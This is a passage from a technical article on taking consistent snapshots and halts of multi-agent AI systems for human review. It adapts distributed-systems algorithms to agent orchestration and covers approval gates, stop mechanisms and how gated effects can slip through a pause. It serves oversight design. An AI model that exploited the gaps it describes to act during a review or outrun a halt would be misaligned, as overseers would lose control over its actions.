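# Consistent snapshots of multi-agent AI systems for human review

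## What makes a reviewed state coherent

A multi-agent AI system is a set of AI agents that work on a task at the same time and exchange messages. Each agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, calls a tool (such as a search engine, a database or a payment service) and reads the result. An orchestrator, ordinary software, schedules the agents, carries their messages and stores the state of the run. In many such systems, a person, an agent or a rule such as "ask before paying more than 1,000 euros" can raise an interrupt, which is a request to pause the run until a human reviewer has made a decision. The reviewer then reads a snapshot, a saved record of the agents' states and the messages between them, and approves or rejects what comes next.

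Taking a snapshot of a single agent is fairly simple. The agent stops, the orchestrator saves its history, and the person reads it. When several agents are working, the state of the run is not stored in any one place. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) lists four properties that such teams share with networks of computers: each agent has only its own local context, the agents work concurrently, they coordinate by messages, and any of them can fail. Unlike computers in a network, agents write to each other in natural language, which can be misread, and their failures can be errors of meaning rather than crashes. These differences hardly matter for snapshots, because the theory depends only on whether an agent has sent a message and whether the message has arrived. Four decades of work on recording the state of distributed systems therefore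 apply to teams of agents, though that work does not ensure that the messages are true.

### Two wrong totals

Suppose a budget agent, A, holds 10,000 euros and a buying agent, B, holds 1,000. A sends B 3,000. The total stays at 11,000 euros, even while the 3,000 is in transit. Around the time of the transfer, a rule interrupts the run, and the orchestrator copies both balances for a finance officer to review.

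If the orchestrator copies A after A sends the money and B before B receives it, the officer reads 7,000 and 1,000, a total of 8,000. If it copies A before the transfer is sent and B after it arrives, the officer reads 10,000 and 4,000, a total of 14,000. In both records, each agent did hold the amount shown when the orchestrator copied it, but the combination is wrong. If the run later restarts from one of these records, the error persists, and 3,000 euros are either missing from the agents' books or counted twice.

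Chandy and Lamport show the same two errors in *Distributed Snapshots*, the 1985 paper that university courses still teach, using a single token that two processes pass back and forth. A careless recording can contain two tokens or none. Lloyd and Freedman call these cases "duplicated" and "disappearing" tokens in their lecture slides, also titled *Distributed Snapshots*. A reviewer who knows the right total of money or tokens will notice such errors. Most agent runs have no total to check, and a record that mixes two moments looks as plausible as a sound one.

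### Events, cuts and channels

Chandy and Lamport's definition of an event helps state the difference between the two errors exactly. An event is an atomic action that may change the state of one process and of at most one channel, which is the path messages take from one process to another. A's payment is one event, which takes A from 10,000 to 7,000 and puts a message worth 3,000 into the channel to B. B's receipt of that message is a separate event.

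Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, defined the order among such events without any reference to clocks. Event *a* happened before event *b*, written *a* → *b*, in three cases:

1. *a* and *b* belong to the same process and *a* comes first.
2. *a* is the sending of a message and *b* is its receipt.
3. Some event *c* lies between them, so that *a* → *c* and *c* → *b*.

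Two events are concurrent if neither happened before the other. In *Consistent Global States of Distributed Systems*, Babaoğlu and Marzullo (1993) prefer the term "causal precedence" because "happens before" suggests clock time. They caution that *a* → *b* means only that *a* may have influenced *b*.

A cut is a choice of one point in each agent's history, with everything up to that point counted as past. It is consistent if it includes every cause of each event in it. That is, if *b* is in the cut and *a* → *b*, *a* is in the cut too. The budget example has one event on each side, so it has exactly four cuts.

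| A's payment | B's receipt | A holds | B holds | Sum of balances | In the channel | Consistent cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| not yet | not yet | 10,000 | 1,000 | 11,000 | nothing | yes |
| done | not yet | 7,000 | 1,000 | 8,000 | 3,000 | yes |
| done | done | 7,000 | 4,000 | 11,000 | nothing | yes |
| not yet | done | 10,000 | 4,000 | 14,000 | no possible value | no |

The total of 8,000 comes from a consistent cut, but the record omits the channel state, meaning the messages that A has sent and B has not yet received. Adding it brings the total to 11,000. The total of 14,000 can't be corrected this way, because B's copy includes the receipt of a message that A's copy doesn't show as sent. This is usually called an orphan message, and no recorded channel state could account for it.

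Kshemkalyani and Singhal (2008), in *Global State and Snapshot Recording Algorithms*, turn this into two conditions on a consistent global state. If the sender's recorded state includes sending a message, the message must be recorded either as in the channel or as received, but not both. If it doesn't, the message must appear in neither place. The 8,000 record breaks the first condition, and the 14,000 record breaks the second. Chandy and Lamport express the same requirement by counting messages. Let *n* be the number of messages A has sent on the channel when A's state is recorded, and *m* the number B has received when B's state is recorded. Consistency requires *n* ≥ *m*, and the channel state must be messages *m* + 1 to *n*. The 8,000 record has *n* = 1 and *m* = 0, so the channel should contain one message. The 14,000 record has *n* = 0 and *m* = 1, which violates *n* ≥ *m*.

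Channel state can determine whom a reviewer blames. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) describes a group of coding agents in which one runs tests, one checks security and a third, the Committer, merges a change if both have cleared it. The tests pass and the result reaches the Committer. A further check then finds a failure, but the Committer merges before the message about it arrives. A reviewer reading a log sorted by sending time sees "failed" before "merged" and may well conclude that the Committer ignored a failing test. A snapshot that includes the channel shows that the failure report had not yet been delivered. The merge may still be a mistake worth reversing, but the fault lies in the timing of the workflow.

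### Why copying in turn and clocks do not solve it

Querying the agents one after another, the obvious way to take a snapshot, can produce both wrong totals. If the orchestrator copies A before the payment leaves and B after it arrives, the sum is 14,000. If it copies B before the payment arrives and A after it leaves, the sum is 8,000.

Babaoğlu and Marzullo describe a case in which three servers send each other requests and wait for replies. A monitor asks each server whose requests it has yet to answer, then uses the responses to build a graph. The graph shows server 1 waiting for 3, 3 waiting for 2, and 2 waiting for 1, so the monitor reports a deadlock. But the system was never deadlocked. Server 1 replied to the monitor before sending a request to server 3, and server 3 replied to the monitor after receiving that request. They call this a ghost deadlock, and point out that querying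 more often makes the graph more current but does not make it consistent. An orchestrator with this flaw could report that three healthy agents are stuck, and the person reading the report might reasonably kill the run.

Recording everything at the same instant requires a common clock, which agents on different machines do not have. Even small differences between their clocks can make the recorded balances inconsistent. Suppose B's clock runs two seconds behind A's, and both agents record their balances when their own clocks reach noon. A records 10,000 and pays B half a second later. The message takes one second. B's clock has still not reached noon when the money arrives, so B records 4,000, and the officer again gets a total of 14,000.

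A perfect clock would fix that error but not the other one. At exactly noon, A may hold 7,000 and B 1,000 while the rest is in transit. Blanton (2025) reminds students of this problem in *Global States* by asking, "What about messages?" Babaoğlu and Marzullo give a protocol for a perfect clock that also records the messages in transit. Every message carries the time it was sent, and after noon each process records the channel state by collecting messages sent before noon until it can be sure that no more are coming.

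Many agent systems route every message through a single orchestrator, which makes a consistent snapshot easier to take but does not guarantee one. Some frameworks run agents in rounds, known as supersteps, and *Safe to Resume?* (2026) notes that the end of a round is a natural boundary for saving. Between rounds, no agent is halfway through a scheduled step. But the orchestrator controls only the work that it schedules. A tool may have started a job on a remote server, or an agent may have written to a file that another agent reads, and saving at the end of a round does not ensure that the snapshot accounts for either.

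### A consistent state may never have existed

A consistent snapshot can also show a state that the run never passed through. Suppose B also returns 500 euros left over from an earlier purchase, just after A sends the 3,000 and before that money arrives. A snapshot could record A before its payment, with 10,000, B after its own, with 500, and the returned 500 in the channel. The sum is 11,000 and there is no orphan message, but A was already down to 7,000 when B sent its 500.

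Chandy and Lamport found the same thing in a small example of their own and asked what use such a recording could be. Their answer relies on swapping concurrent events. The two payments are concurrent, so neither could have affected the other. B could just as well have paid first, and the system would then have passed through the recorded state. More generally, they prove that the system could have gone from its state at the start of the recording to the state their marker algorithm records, and from there to its state at the end. The next section explains the algorithm.

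This is usually enough for a person deciding whether a run should go on. The total is right, and the run could properly continue from the recorded state. Conclusions about lasting conditions also hold. If the agents are deadlocked in the record, they are deadlocked when the recording ends, because a deadlock does not resolve by itself. But an auditor who wants to know whether A ever held 10,000 while B held only 500 would get the wrong answer. And if the agents keep running, the record starts to go out of date as soon as it is complete.

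### What the reviewer needs

The EU AI Act already contains a general duty of this kind. Its consolidated text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". Article 14 does not define "safe state". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) applies the duty from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use (Annex III) and from 2 August 2028 to those that fall under EU product legislation (Annex I).

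A reviewed state of several agents can be called coherent when four conditions hold: the state is consistent, it covers what matters, no gated effect occurs during the review, and the decision applies only to what the person reviewed. Each condition can fail while the other three hold.

The first requirement is consistency, which here means a consistent cut together with its channel contents. Without it, the finance officer can receive the 14,000 record and approve an order for 12,000 euros that the agents cannot pay. This can happen even if the record includes both agents and every component that matters, nothing happens while the officer reads, and the approval is valid for this record alone.

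Coverage fails when the record is sound but leaves out state the reviewer needs. *Safe to Resume?* examined 12 systems that save and restore agents. One common type saves the conversation history, the progress of the workflow, the agents' memory and the pending steps, but not the workspace (the files the agents work on) or the state of running programs. If B keeps its draft order in a file, the officer can read an accurate account of balances and messages, approve "place the drafted order", and never see that the draft is for forty laptops instead of four. A full copy of an agent's context does not make up for missing outside state. *CoAgent* (2026) explains that an agent observes the outside world only through tool calls, and a value it has read stays the same in its context after the real value changes. The price in the context may therefore be a week old. A later section discusses where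 to draw the boundary of a snapshot.

The third condition concerns effects, meaning changes outside the orchestrator such as a payment, an email or a database write. A gated effect is one that is supposed to wait for approval. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) requires that no gated effect of the run execute between the pause and the decision. Suppose B asks to spend 2,500 euros and its branch of the workflow pauses, while a parallel branch pays the supplier a deposit that also needed approval. The snapshot still correctly records the moment before the payment, but if the officer rejects the plan, the deposit has already been paid. Khan tested six open-source frameworks with small workflows that involved no language model. In all five that offer approval before an action, gated effects executed during the pause. Agents may still read and draft during the review, because Khan counts an effect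 as executed only once the tool can no longer take it back by itself.

Even if nothing leaks during the pause, the approval can end up applied to an action the officer didn't review. The officer approves an order for 2,500 euros. The run continues, B looks up the price again and finds 2,900, and the orchestrator lets the order through because the officer approved the step called "place order". *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) proposes a strict rule under which an approval is valid for one use and becomes void if the target, the value or the underlying state changes. Approvals can also arrive too late. According to *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), if someone stops a run while an approval request is still on the screen, clicking "Allow" afterwards can still run the step unless the stop also withdrew every open request.

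## Recording a consistent state while the agents keep running

A reviewer can see a consistent state of a multi-agent system while the agents keep working. Chandy and Lamport designed their snapshot algorithm to run alongside a system's ordinary work without altering it. They compare the task to photographing a sky full of migrating birds, where one picture cannot cover the scene and the birds keep moving, but the pictures must still fit together.

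### The marker algorithm

The algorithm works for a fixed set of processes, here agents, that do not fail and are linked by one-way channels. Each channel delivers every message, in the order they were sent ("first in, first out", or FIFO), after a delay of any finite length. The agents share no clock or memory, and each can record only its own state and the messages it sends and receives.

To coordinate, the agents send each other markers, control messages that travel along the same channels as ordinary messages and have no effect on the work. Two rules govern them:

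- **Sending.** After an agent records its state, it sends one marker on each outgoing channel, before it sends anything else on that channel.
- **Receiving.** If a marker arrives and the agent has not yet recorded its state, it does so before taking any further message from that channel, and it records the channel as empty. If it has already recorded its state, it records the channel as holding the messages that arrived on it since then and before the marker.

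Any agent can start a snapshot by recording its own state, and several can start at once. An agent's part is complete when it has received a marker on every incoming channel. Chandy and Lamport show that every agent finishes in finite time if each one that didn't start the snapshot can be reached through a path of channels from one that did. Something must then collect the parts, and the orchestrator would be a natural choice in an agent system.

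Each snapshot sends one marker over every channel. If every agent can write to every other, *n* agents have *n*(*n* − 1) one-way channels, so 5 agents send 20 markers, 50 agents send 2,450, and 10,000 agents would send almost 100 million. Nakamura, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *A cooperative partial snapshot algorithm for checkpoint-rollback recovery*, consider this approach impractical for systems with a huge number of nodes. For five agents, the overhead is trivial compared with that of a single model call.

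### The budget example, step by step

The budget agent A again starts with 10,000 euros and the buying agent B with 1,000. This time A pays B 3,000 and then another 200, while B sends A a refund of 500. A starts the snapshot between its two payments.

| Step | Event | A holds | B holds | Added to the snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A sends 3,000 | 7,000 | 1,000 | |
| 2 | A records its state and sends a marker | 7,000 | 1,000 | A: 7,000 |
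| 3 | A sends 200 | 6,800 | 1,000 | |
| 4 | B sends a refund of 500 | 6,800 | 500 | |
| 5 | B receives the 3,000 | 6,800 | 3,500 | |
| 6 | B receives A's marker, records its state and sends a marker | 6,800 | 3,500 | B: 3,500; channel from A to B: empty |
| 7 | B receives the 200 | 6,800 | 3,700 | |
| 8 | A receives the 500 | 7,300 | 3,700 | |
| 9 | A receives B's marker | 7,300 | 3,700 | channel from B to A: 500 |

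The snapshot adds up to 7,000 + 3,500 + 500 = 11,000 euros. The payment of 200 is correctly absent, because the recorded 7,000 still includes that money. The refund reached A after A had recorded its state but before B's marker, so A records it as in flight.

The run never passed through this state. By the time B held 3,500, A was down to 6,800, with 200 on its way to B and 500 on its way to A.

### Why the recorded cut is consistent

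The snapshot is consistent because no agent's recorded state can include the receipt of a message sent after its sender recorded its own state. Suppose A records its state and then sends B a message. By the sending rule, A has already sent its marker on that channel. The channel preserves order, so B receives the marker first, and by the receiving rule B records its state before it takes the message. The same holds for every pair of agents. It also holds for longer chains of causes, because a chain from an event after the cut to an event before it would have to include a message sent after the cut and received before it.

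The channel records are correct for a similar reason. Every message that A sent before recording its state reaches B ahead of A's marker. If the message arrives before B records its own state, that state includes it. Otherwise, B adds it to the channel record. The snapshot therefore includes each of these messages exactly once and leaves out any that A sent later.

### A state the run could have passed through

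Chandy and Lamport's theorem, mentioned in the previous section, shows that the system could have passed through the recorded state, *S\**, between its actual state when the recording started and its actual state when the recording ended.

The proof sorts the ordinary events into those that an agent performed before it recorded its state and those it performed afterwards. In the budget example, the actual order was:

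1. A sends 3,000 (before)
2. A sends 200 (after)
3. B sends 500 (before)
4. B receives 3,000 (before)
5. B receives 200 (after)
6. A receives 500 (after)

Only A's payment of 200 is out of place. Swapping it with B's refund, and then with B's receipt of the 3,000, puts all the "before" events first. After those events in the new order, A holds 7,000, B holds 3,500 and 500 is in flight to A, which matches the snapshot.

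These swaps are always valid. When an "after" event immediately precedes a "before" event, the two must belong to different agents, because each agent's "before" events all precede its "after" events. The "before" event also cannot be the receipt of a message sent in the "after" event, because the marker would have arrived first and made the receipt an "after" event. Neither event depends on the other, so the system ends up in the same state whichever comes first. All the swaps happen between the start and end of the recording, so the system's states at those two points don't change.

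*On Distributed Snapshots* (Lai and Yang, 1987) gives a shorter proof. It takes the actual run and delays everything each agent did after recording its state by the time the whole snapshot took. Every message still arrives after it is sent, because no message sent after its sender's recording arrived before its receiver's recording. The delayed run is therefore possible, and at the moment the original snapshot ended, all the agents in it are in their recorded states.

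In an asynchronous system, there are no bounds on how long messages take or how fast processes run. According to *Causality, Knowledge and Coordination in Distributed Systems* (2011), no protocol can guarantee that the state it records in such a system actually occurred.

### Questions the record can answer

Chandy and Lamport built the algorithm to detect stable properties, which stay true once they are true. Their examples are that a computation has terminated, that the system is deadlocked, and that all tokens in a ring have disappeared.

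To test for such a property, the orchestrator records *S\** and checks whether the property holds there. Suppose a snapshot runs from 12:00:00 to 12:00:04 and the question is whether the agents are deadlocked. If they are deadlocked in *S\**, they still are at 12:00:04. If they are not, the orchestrator learns only that they were not deadlocked at 12:00:00. A deadlock may have formed since then, and the orchestrator needs another snapshot to rule that out.

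Whether a property is stable depends on the system. Chandy and Lamport concede that deadlock is not stable if something can break it. Many orchestrators cancel a step that has waited too long, so the record can show A and B waiting for each other even though they no longer are a minute later.

The same reasoning covers quantities that only grow. Mattern (1993) points out in *Efficient Algorithms for Distributed Snapshots and Global Virtual Time Approximation* that even an outdated snapshot gives a lower bound on their current value. One of his examples is the total number of messages sent. An agent team's cumulative spending also only grows, provided refunds do not reduce it. If the snapshot shows 5,000 euros spent, the team has spent at least 5,000 by now, and a reviewer enforcing a limit of 4,000 can act immediately.

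A reviewer cannot safely answer other questions from the record. A's balance can rise and fall, so the officer cannot infer from the 7,000 in the example what A can pay now. If the officer had relied on that figure to approve an order for 6,900 at step 6, A could not have paid. The answer to "Is any agent about to send an email?" can also change. The record also cannot show whether two things happened at the same moment. Babaoğlu and Marzullo add that two monitors observing one run can each build a consistent state and still reach conflicting conclusions about it. Two reviewers who disagree about what the agents were doing may therefore both have sound snapshots.

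Even uncoordinated copies can be enough to detect a deadlock. Lai and Yang consider a group in which every process is idle and waits only for others in the group, with no messages in transit between them. They prove that if the copied states show these conditions, the deadlock is real, even if each process chose when to make its copy. To establish that no messages are in transit, it is enough to check that the number sent equals the number received on every channel within the group. The ghost deadlock from the previous section, which came from a graph of unanswered requests, would not meet these conditions because server 1 was not yet waiting for server 3 in the copied states.

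### When messages overtake one another

The proof of consistency relied on messages staying in order on a channel. Without that order, the marker algorithm can record a total that is too high or too low. Suppose A's later payment of 200 overtakes the marker. B then holds 3,700 when the marker arrives, and the snapshot totals 7,000 + 3,700 + 500 = 11,200 euros. If the marker instead overtakes the payment of 3,000, B records 500 and an empty channel, and the total is 8,000.

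The simplest fix is to restore message order. Babaoğlu and Marzullo describe how the sender numbers its messages and the receiver holds back any that arrive early. If the markers are numbered too, the algorithm works as before, although one slow message now delays all those sent after it. Mattern cites a result by Taylor that if order isn't restored, the snapshot algorithm must either sometimes delay ordinary messages or attach information to them.

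Lai and Yang attach a single bit, which they describe as a colour:

1. Every process starts white and turns red when it records its state.
2. Every message carries the colour that its sender had when sending it.
3. A white process records its state whenever convenient, but at the latest when a red message arrives, before it accepts that message.

Markers are unnecessary because a red message makes any white agent that receives it record its state before accepting the message. If an agent sends nothing after recording its state, it has no later messages that could make the snapshot inconsistent. For example, suppose that A's red payment of 200 overtakes the white 3,000 and reaches B just after B has sent its refund. B is still white, so it records its balance of 500 and turns red before accepting the 200.

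To account for messages in transit, each process keeps a history of everything it has sent and received on each channel and submits it with its recorded state. A's history shows that A sent 3,000 to B, but B's history doesn't show B receiving it, so the 3,000 was in flight. The same comparison shows that the refund of 500 was also in flight. The total is 7,000 + 500 + 3,000 + 500 = 11,000.

Complete histories take up space, though Lai and Yang note that processes can clear them after each snapshot. An agent that never receives a red message must eventually record its state on its own, or the initiator must ensure that a signal reaches every agent.

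Mattern's method avoids the histories. He observes that the messages in transit are exactly the white messages that red processes receive, so a red process that receives one can forward a copy to the initiator. To let the initiator determine when it has all the copies, each process keeps a count of messages sent minus messages received and includes it in the recorded state. In the example, A and B had each sent one message and received none, so each count is +1. The sum is 2, so the initiator waits for two copies, the 3,000 forwarded by B and the 500 forwarded by A.

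If forwarding every message is impractical, a variant with separate counts for each recipient needs at most two rounds. In the first round, a control message visits every process to collect the recorded states and count the white messages still in transit to each one. In the second, it waits at each process until that process's white messages have arrived. Repeated snapshots need a third colour so that a process can distinguish a message sent before the last snapshot from one sent after the next snapshot.

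### Do separately saved states fit together?

Agents may save their states independently, leaving someone to work out afterwards whether a given set of them forms a consistent cut. Timestamps often aren't enough to determine this. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed architecture for distributed agents, treats a timestamp as an interval around the clock reading, as wide as the clock's possible error. If two intervals overlap, the order of the events has to be determined from other information, such as an explicit record of which event depended on which.

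Vector clocks supply such a record. Each agent keeps a list of numbers, one for every agent in the team, all starting at zero. It adds one to its own number at each event and attaches the list to every message it sends. When it receives a message, it raises each of its numbers to the value in the message if that is higher, then adds one to its own number. The list therefore shows how many of each agent's events could have influenced the present state of the agent that keeps it.

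Two saved states are consistent if neither reflects more of the other agent's events than that agent's own saved state does. Let *V*(A)[B] be the number that A's saved list holds for B. The condition is then *V*(A)[A] ≥ *V*(B)[A] and *V*(B)[B] ≥ *V*(A)[B]. A set of states forms a consistent cut if every pair meets this condition.

For the payments in the table above, with A's number first, the lists are as follows.

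| A's event | A's list | B's event | B's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| sends 3,000 | (1, 0) | sends 500 | (0, 1) |
| sends 200 | (2, 0) | receives 3,000 | (1, 2) |
| receives 500 | (3, 1) | receives 200 | (2, 3) |

The marker algorithm recorded A at (1, 0) and B at (1, 2). B's state reflects one event of A's, which A's own state includes, and A's state reflects none of B's, so the pair is consistent. If B had instead saved its state after receiving the 200, at (2, 3), it would reflect two events of A's, but A's saved state includes only one. That pair would be inconsistent, with the same error that produced the total of 11,200.

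The two events in the pair that passes are not concurrent, because A's payment caused B's receipt. A program that accepted only concurrent events would reject this valid snapshot.

The test doesn't identify which messages were in flight, so even if the saved states pass, the agents still need histories or copies of those messages. If the states fail, restarting the run can mean discarding a lot of work. Nakamura and colleagues describe how the receiver of an orphan message has to go back to an older saved state. Doing so may turn messages it had sent into new orphans, which forces other processes to go back as well. This "domino effect" has no fixed limit. Agents that save only when convenient therefore can't count on their latest saves being consistent with each other.

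The clocks themselves add little overhead in a small team. Bollig built them into a framework for language-model agents, along with a monitor that checks conditions such as "the tests have passed for this version". With four participants, each message carried about 1.2 KB of clock and monitoring data. Processing took 0.05 to 0.07 milliseconds per event, far less than a model call, not counting the time to encode and send messages. But the data grow with the team, and in a synthetic test they rose from 1.1 KB per message with 2 participants to 17 KB with 32. Bollig's scheme also tolerates messages that arrive out of order, because an older list can't overwrite the newer numbers an agent already has.

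### Where agent systems break the assumptions

An agent that makes several web requests in parallel has no FIFO channel. The requests can travel over separate connections and the answers can return in any order, so a marker sent as another request cannot separate the messages sent before it from those sent after it. Numbering or colouring the messages solves this if the software at both ends supports it, but many services agents use belong to other companies and will not forward a marker or a colour.

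How much this matters depends on where the service's output goes. A model provider returns its answer to A. As long as it keeps nothing that another agent can read, it can't carry influence from A to B, and their recorded states remain consistent. A pending request belongs with the in-flight messages. A hosted message queue, ticket system or payment service can carry influence between agents, because A can write to it and B can read from it. If A records 7,000 and then pays B the 200 through an outside service, the money can reach B and be recorded there before any marker arrives, which makes the recorded total 11,200 again.

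Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) warn in *Beaver* that a single such non-participant can make every snapshot useless. They doubt that developers can solve the problem by writing markers into the content of messages, since a service that copies and reorders messages internally is unlikely to keep the markers in the right place. Their own solution requires no changes to the outside services. All traffic from outside enters the group through one gateway, which starts the snapshot and then marks every message it lets in. Any member that receives a marked message records its own state before processing the message.

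The proof resembles the one for markers. If A acts after recording its state, the gateway must already have started the snapshot, since every recording traces back to the gateway. Any outside effect of A's action can reach B only through the gateway, which marks it, so B records its state before processing it. The gateway does not need to monitor outgoing traffic or outside events. The result holds even if a person reads A's output and types something into B.

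With several gateways, an outside message can enter through one that has not yet started marking. Yu and colleagues prove that the snapshot is still consistent if the gap between the first and last gateways' start times is shorter than the quickest possible trip from a gateway, through a group member, to the outside and back to a gateway. Their controller uses a single clock to measure an upper limit on that gap and discards any snapshot that might be inconsistent. In their tests, fewer than 5 percent of snapshots failed this check, even with the outside machines in the same data centre.

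Agent teams also change in size, because an agent may start subagents whenever the task calls for them. Nakamura and colleagues point out that Chandy and Lamport's proof covers a fixed set of processes. Suppose A records 7,000 euros, then starts a subagent D and gives it 200. If D pays the 200 to B before A's marker reaches B, B records 3,700, and the snapshot counts the 200 in both A's record and B's.

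Nakamura and colleagues prevent this by requiring a node taking part in a snapshot to send a marker to any new partner before its first ordinary message. A would send D a marker before the money, and D would do the same with B, so B would record its state before the 200 arrived. Colouring gives the same protection if starting an agent counts as sending it a message, because a subagent of a red agent then starts red.

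Their method also determines which nodes belong in the snapshot. Each node keeps a list of the nodes it has exchanged messages with and sends markers only to those. The initiator collects the lists until every node named in them has reported. The amount of work therefore depends on the size of the group that has communicated, which may be a small part of a large run. If two nodes start snapshots at about the same time and their groups overlap, as could happen when two people interrupt the same run, the initiators check with each other that both groups are complete before either finishes.

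A node may leave only after it has taken a snapshot. For agents, this means saving a subagent's state before deleting it. *Causal-Temporal Event Graphs* (2026) describes systems in which a subagent builds its own record and hands it over only when finished to the parent, which attaches it as a single unit. A snapshot of the parent taken while the subagent is running shows that the subagent started but none of its work since. The orchestrator has to include the subagent's state in the snapshot or show the reviewer that its task is unfinished.

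If an agent crashes before sending its markers, its neighbours wait for them indefinitely and the snapshot never completes. Yu and colleagues' controller invalidates a snapshot and takes another if an expected acknowledgement doesn't arrive. An orchestrator could do the same after a time limit.

The remaining difficulty is that both rules depend on each agent being able to record its own state in one indivisible step. *Asynchronous Checkpoint for Eventually Consistent Databases* (2025) identifies this requirement as a shortcoming of the algorithm for large databases. An agent that is halfway through a model response while a tool rewrites its files is no easier to copy than a large database.

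### When every message passes through one orchestrator

A single orchestrator removes much of this work. Suppose it keeps one log and records each message when it accepts it from an agent and again when it delivers it. Any point in this log is a consistent cut of the messages, because the orchestrator can't deliver a message before accepting it. The messages in flight at that point are those logged as accepted but not yet as delivered. This works even if messages overtake one another, and a new agent only adds another entry to the log.

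Whether the agents' states fit that cut depends on where they are kept. In many systems, an agent is a stored conversation that the orchestrator sends to a model at each step. The orchestrator can then save the conversations, the log position and the undelivered messages together, and count any unfinished model call as in flight. If agents run as separate programs with their own memory, the problem returns on a smaller scale, because A may have deducted the 200 from its balance while the message is still on its way to the orchestrator. Reading A's memory directly at that moment gives 6,800 for A, 3,500 for B and 500 in the queue, a total of 10,800 that omits the 200 in transit.

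Markers solve this too. The orchestrator records its own state and sends a marker to every agent, and each agent records its state and sends a marker back. A team of 50 therefore needs 100 markers, two per agent, instead of 2,450. If results from outside tools also come in through the orchestrator, it can serve as the single gateway in Yu and colleagues' scheme.

The log still doesn't include anything agents pass to each other through files or outside services. An orchestrator that runs on several servers for speed or reliability may also lack a single log. If so, its servers have to agree on when the snapshot begins, as several gateways do.

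## Stopping every agent in a consistent state

A snapshot taken while the agents run shows a reviewer a past state, but the agents keep running while the reviewer reads it, which can take a while. In *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) gave six people with experience of language models the logs of two failed runs by a team of five agents. The logs were 71 and 90 messages long, and participants had 15 minutes for each. On average, they read for about 10 minutes before trying to change anything.

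An interrupt therefore has to stop the agents as well as record them. Programmers faced this problem in the 1980s when debugging programs that ran on several machines. In an ordinary program, a breakpoint is a condition, such as entering a certain procedure, at which the program stops so that the programmer can inspect it. Debuggers for agents also use breakpoints. *AgentStepper* (2026), for example, lets developers set them before and after each model query and tool call. But when a program runs on several machines, no command to stop can reach them all at the same moment.

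### The halting algorithm

*Breakpoints and Halting in Distributed Programs* (Miller and Choi, 1988) changes the marker algorithm so that an agent stops instead of recording its state and carrying on. The control message becomes a halt marker, which carries a number called the halt_id. Each agent stores the highest halt_id it has seen, starting from zero.

1. An agent that decides to stop the run adds one to its number, sends a halt marker with the new number on every outgoing channel, and halts.
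2. An agent that receives a halt marker with a higher number than its own adopts that number, sends a halt marker on every outgoing channel, and halts.
3. An agent ignores any other halt marker, since it has already halted for that number or the marker is left over from an earlier halt.

Miller and Choi prove that the halted state is the same as the one the marker algorithm would have recorded. Each agent halts when it would have recorded its state. Messages that it has not yet received then wait on its incoming channels, with each sender's halt marker behind the last of them. The messages ahead of the marker are exactly those that the marker algorithm would have recorded as in flight, so a review tool can recover every in-flight message by reading each channel up to the marker.

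The halted state has one advantage over a recorded state, which the run may never have passed through. Once the last agent has halted, the system is actually in the halted state and stays there. The halting algorithm carries out the delayed run that is only hypothetical in Lai and Yang's proof. If the halted state shows A with 10,000 euros and B with 500, they did hold those amounts at the same time.

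Agents can also halt consistently without markers. If every agent stops and no more messages are delivered, the final state is consistent no matter how the order to stop arrived. Markers let the orchestrator know that each channel's contents are complete, which it would otherwise have to check by comparing counts of messages sent and received.

The basic algorithm has two weaknesses. An agent that rarely exchanges messages may keep working long after the others have stopped. And if C sends messages to B but never receives any, a halt that starts at B can't reach C. Miller and Choi fix both by adding a debugger process with a channel to and from every other process. The debugger never halts, and its messages interrupt the other processes instead of waiting to be read.

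An orchestrator can take this role. Miller and Choi advised against routing all ordinary messages through the debugger, because this would add overhead, change the program's behaviour and take work to build. But many agent systems already route their messages through a central component for other reasons. Epperson and colleagues built AGDebugger on a framework with one central message queue, which a user can pause or step through one message at a time. Pausing the queue stops new deliveries, but an agent already handling a message may still finish its model and tool calls.

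### Between the trigger and the halt

Suppose the rule about payments over 1,000 euros interrupts B. A and C keep working until they receive the order to halt and act on it. The halted state is consistent, but it includes everything they did after B stopped. Any payments or emails they sent in that time have already gone out (a later section deals with such effects).

Even within B, the halt can come later than the trigger. *Consistent Detection of Global Predicates* (Cooper and Marzullo, 1991) describes a small but significant delay when a separate program watches for a condition and then stops the process. Its remedy is a sensor that stops the process first and reports afterwards. For a spending rule, this means putting the check in the payment call itself, because a monitor that reads B's log would find the payment only after B had made it.

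The length of the gap depends mostly on the slowest agent, which the next section covers, but also on what counts as halted. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* requires that after a stop no tool starts, no new model request is created, and helper agents stop too. This is hard to get entirely right. One of the paper's stop tests failed once in ten grouped runs, and the developers found no cause.

Stopping another part of the system does not replace stopping every agent. *The Law of Stop* (2026) lists six sites at which someone could halt an agent system, from the model down to the power supply, and argues that a halt at any single site does not stop the whole system. For instance, if the model stops answering, tool calls that an agent has already issued still run.

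Miller and Choi also describe a way to trace how the halt spread. Each process adds its name to the halt marker before passing it on, so the marker that stops C lists the agents that had already halted along its route. A reviewer can use this list and the times of the halts to judge which agents' latest entries were most likely made after the trigger.

### The earliest state that contains the trigger

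The longer the other agents keep running after the trigger, the more information about what led to it they may overwrite. *Causal distributed breakpoints* (Fowler and Zwaenepoel, 1990) describes a method that leaves the triggering process where it stopped and restores every other process to the earliest state that reflects all the events that happened before the trigger. The restored states exclude events concurrent with the trigger.

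Adding a third agent to the budget example shows the difference. C is a research agent that looks up prices and buys market reports. A starts with 10,000 euros, B with 1,000 and C with none.

| Order | Event | Relation to the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A sends B 3,000, which B receives | before |
| 2 | C finds a price of 25 euros per headset, notes it and sends it to B, which receives it | before |
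| 3 | B drafts an order for 100 headsets at 2,500 euros, and the rule interrupts it | the trigger |
| 4 | A sends C 5,000 for a market report, which C receives | concurrent |
| 5 | C checks the price again, finds 29 euros, overwrites its note and sends B a correction | concurrent |
| 6 | B's halt markers reach A and C, and both halt | after |

The two methods now show the officer different states.

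| | Halted state | Causal breakpoint |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 euros | 7,000 euros |
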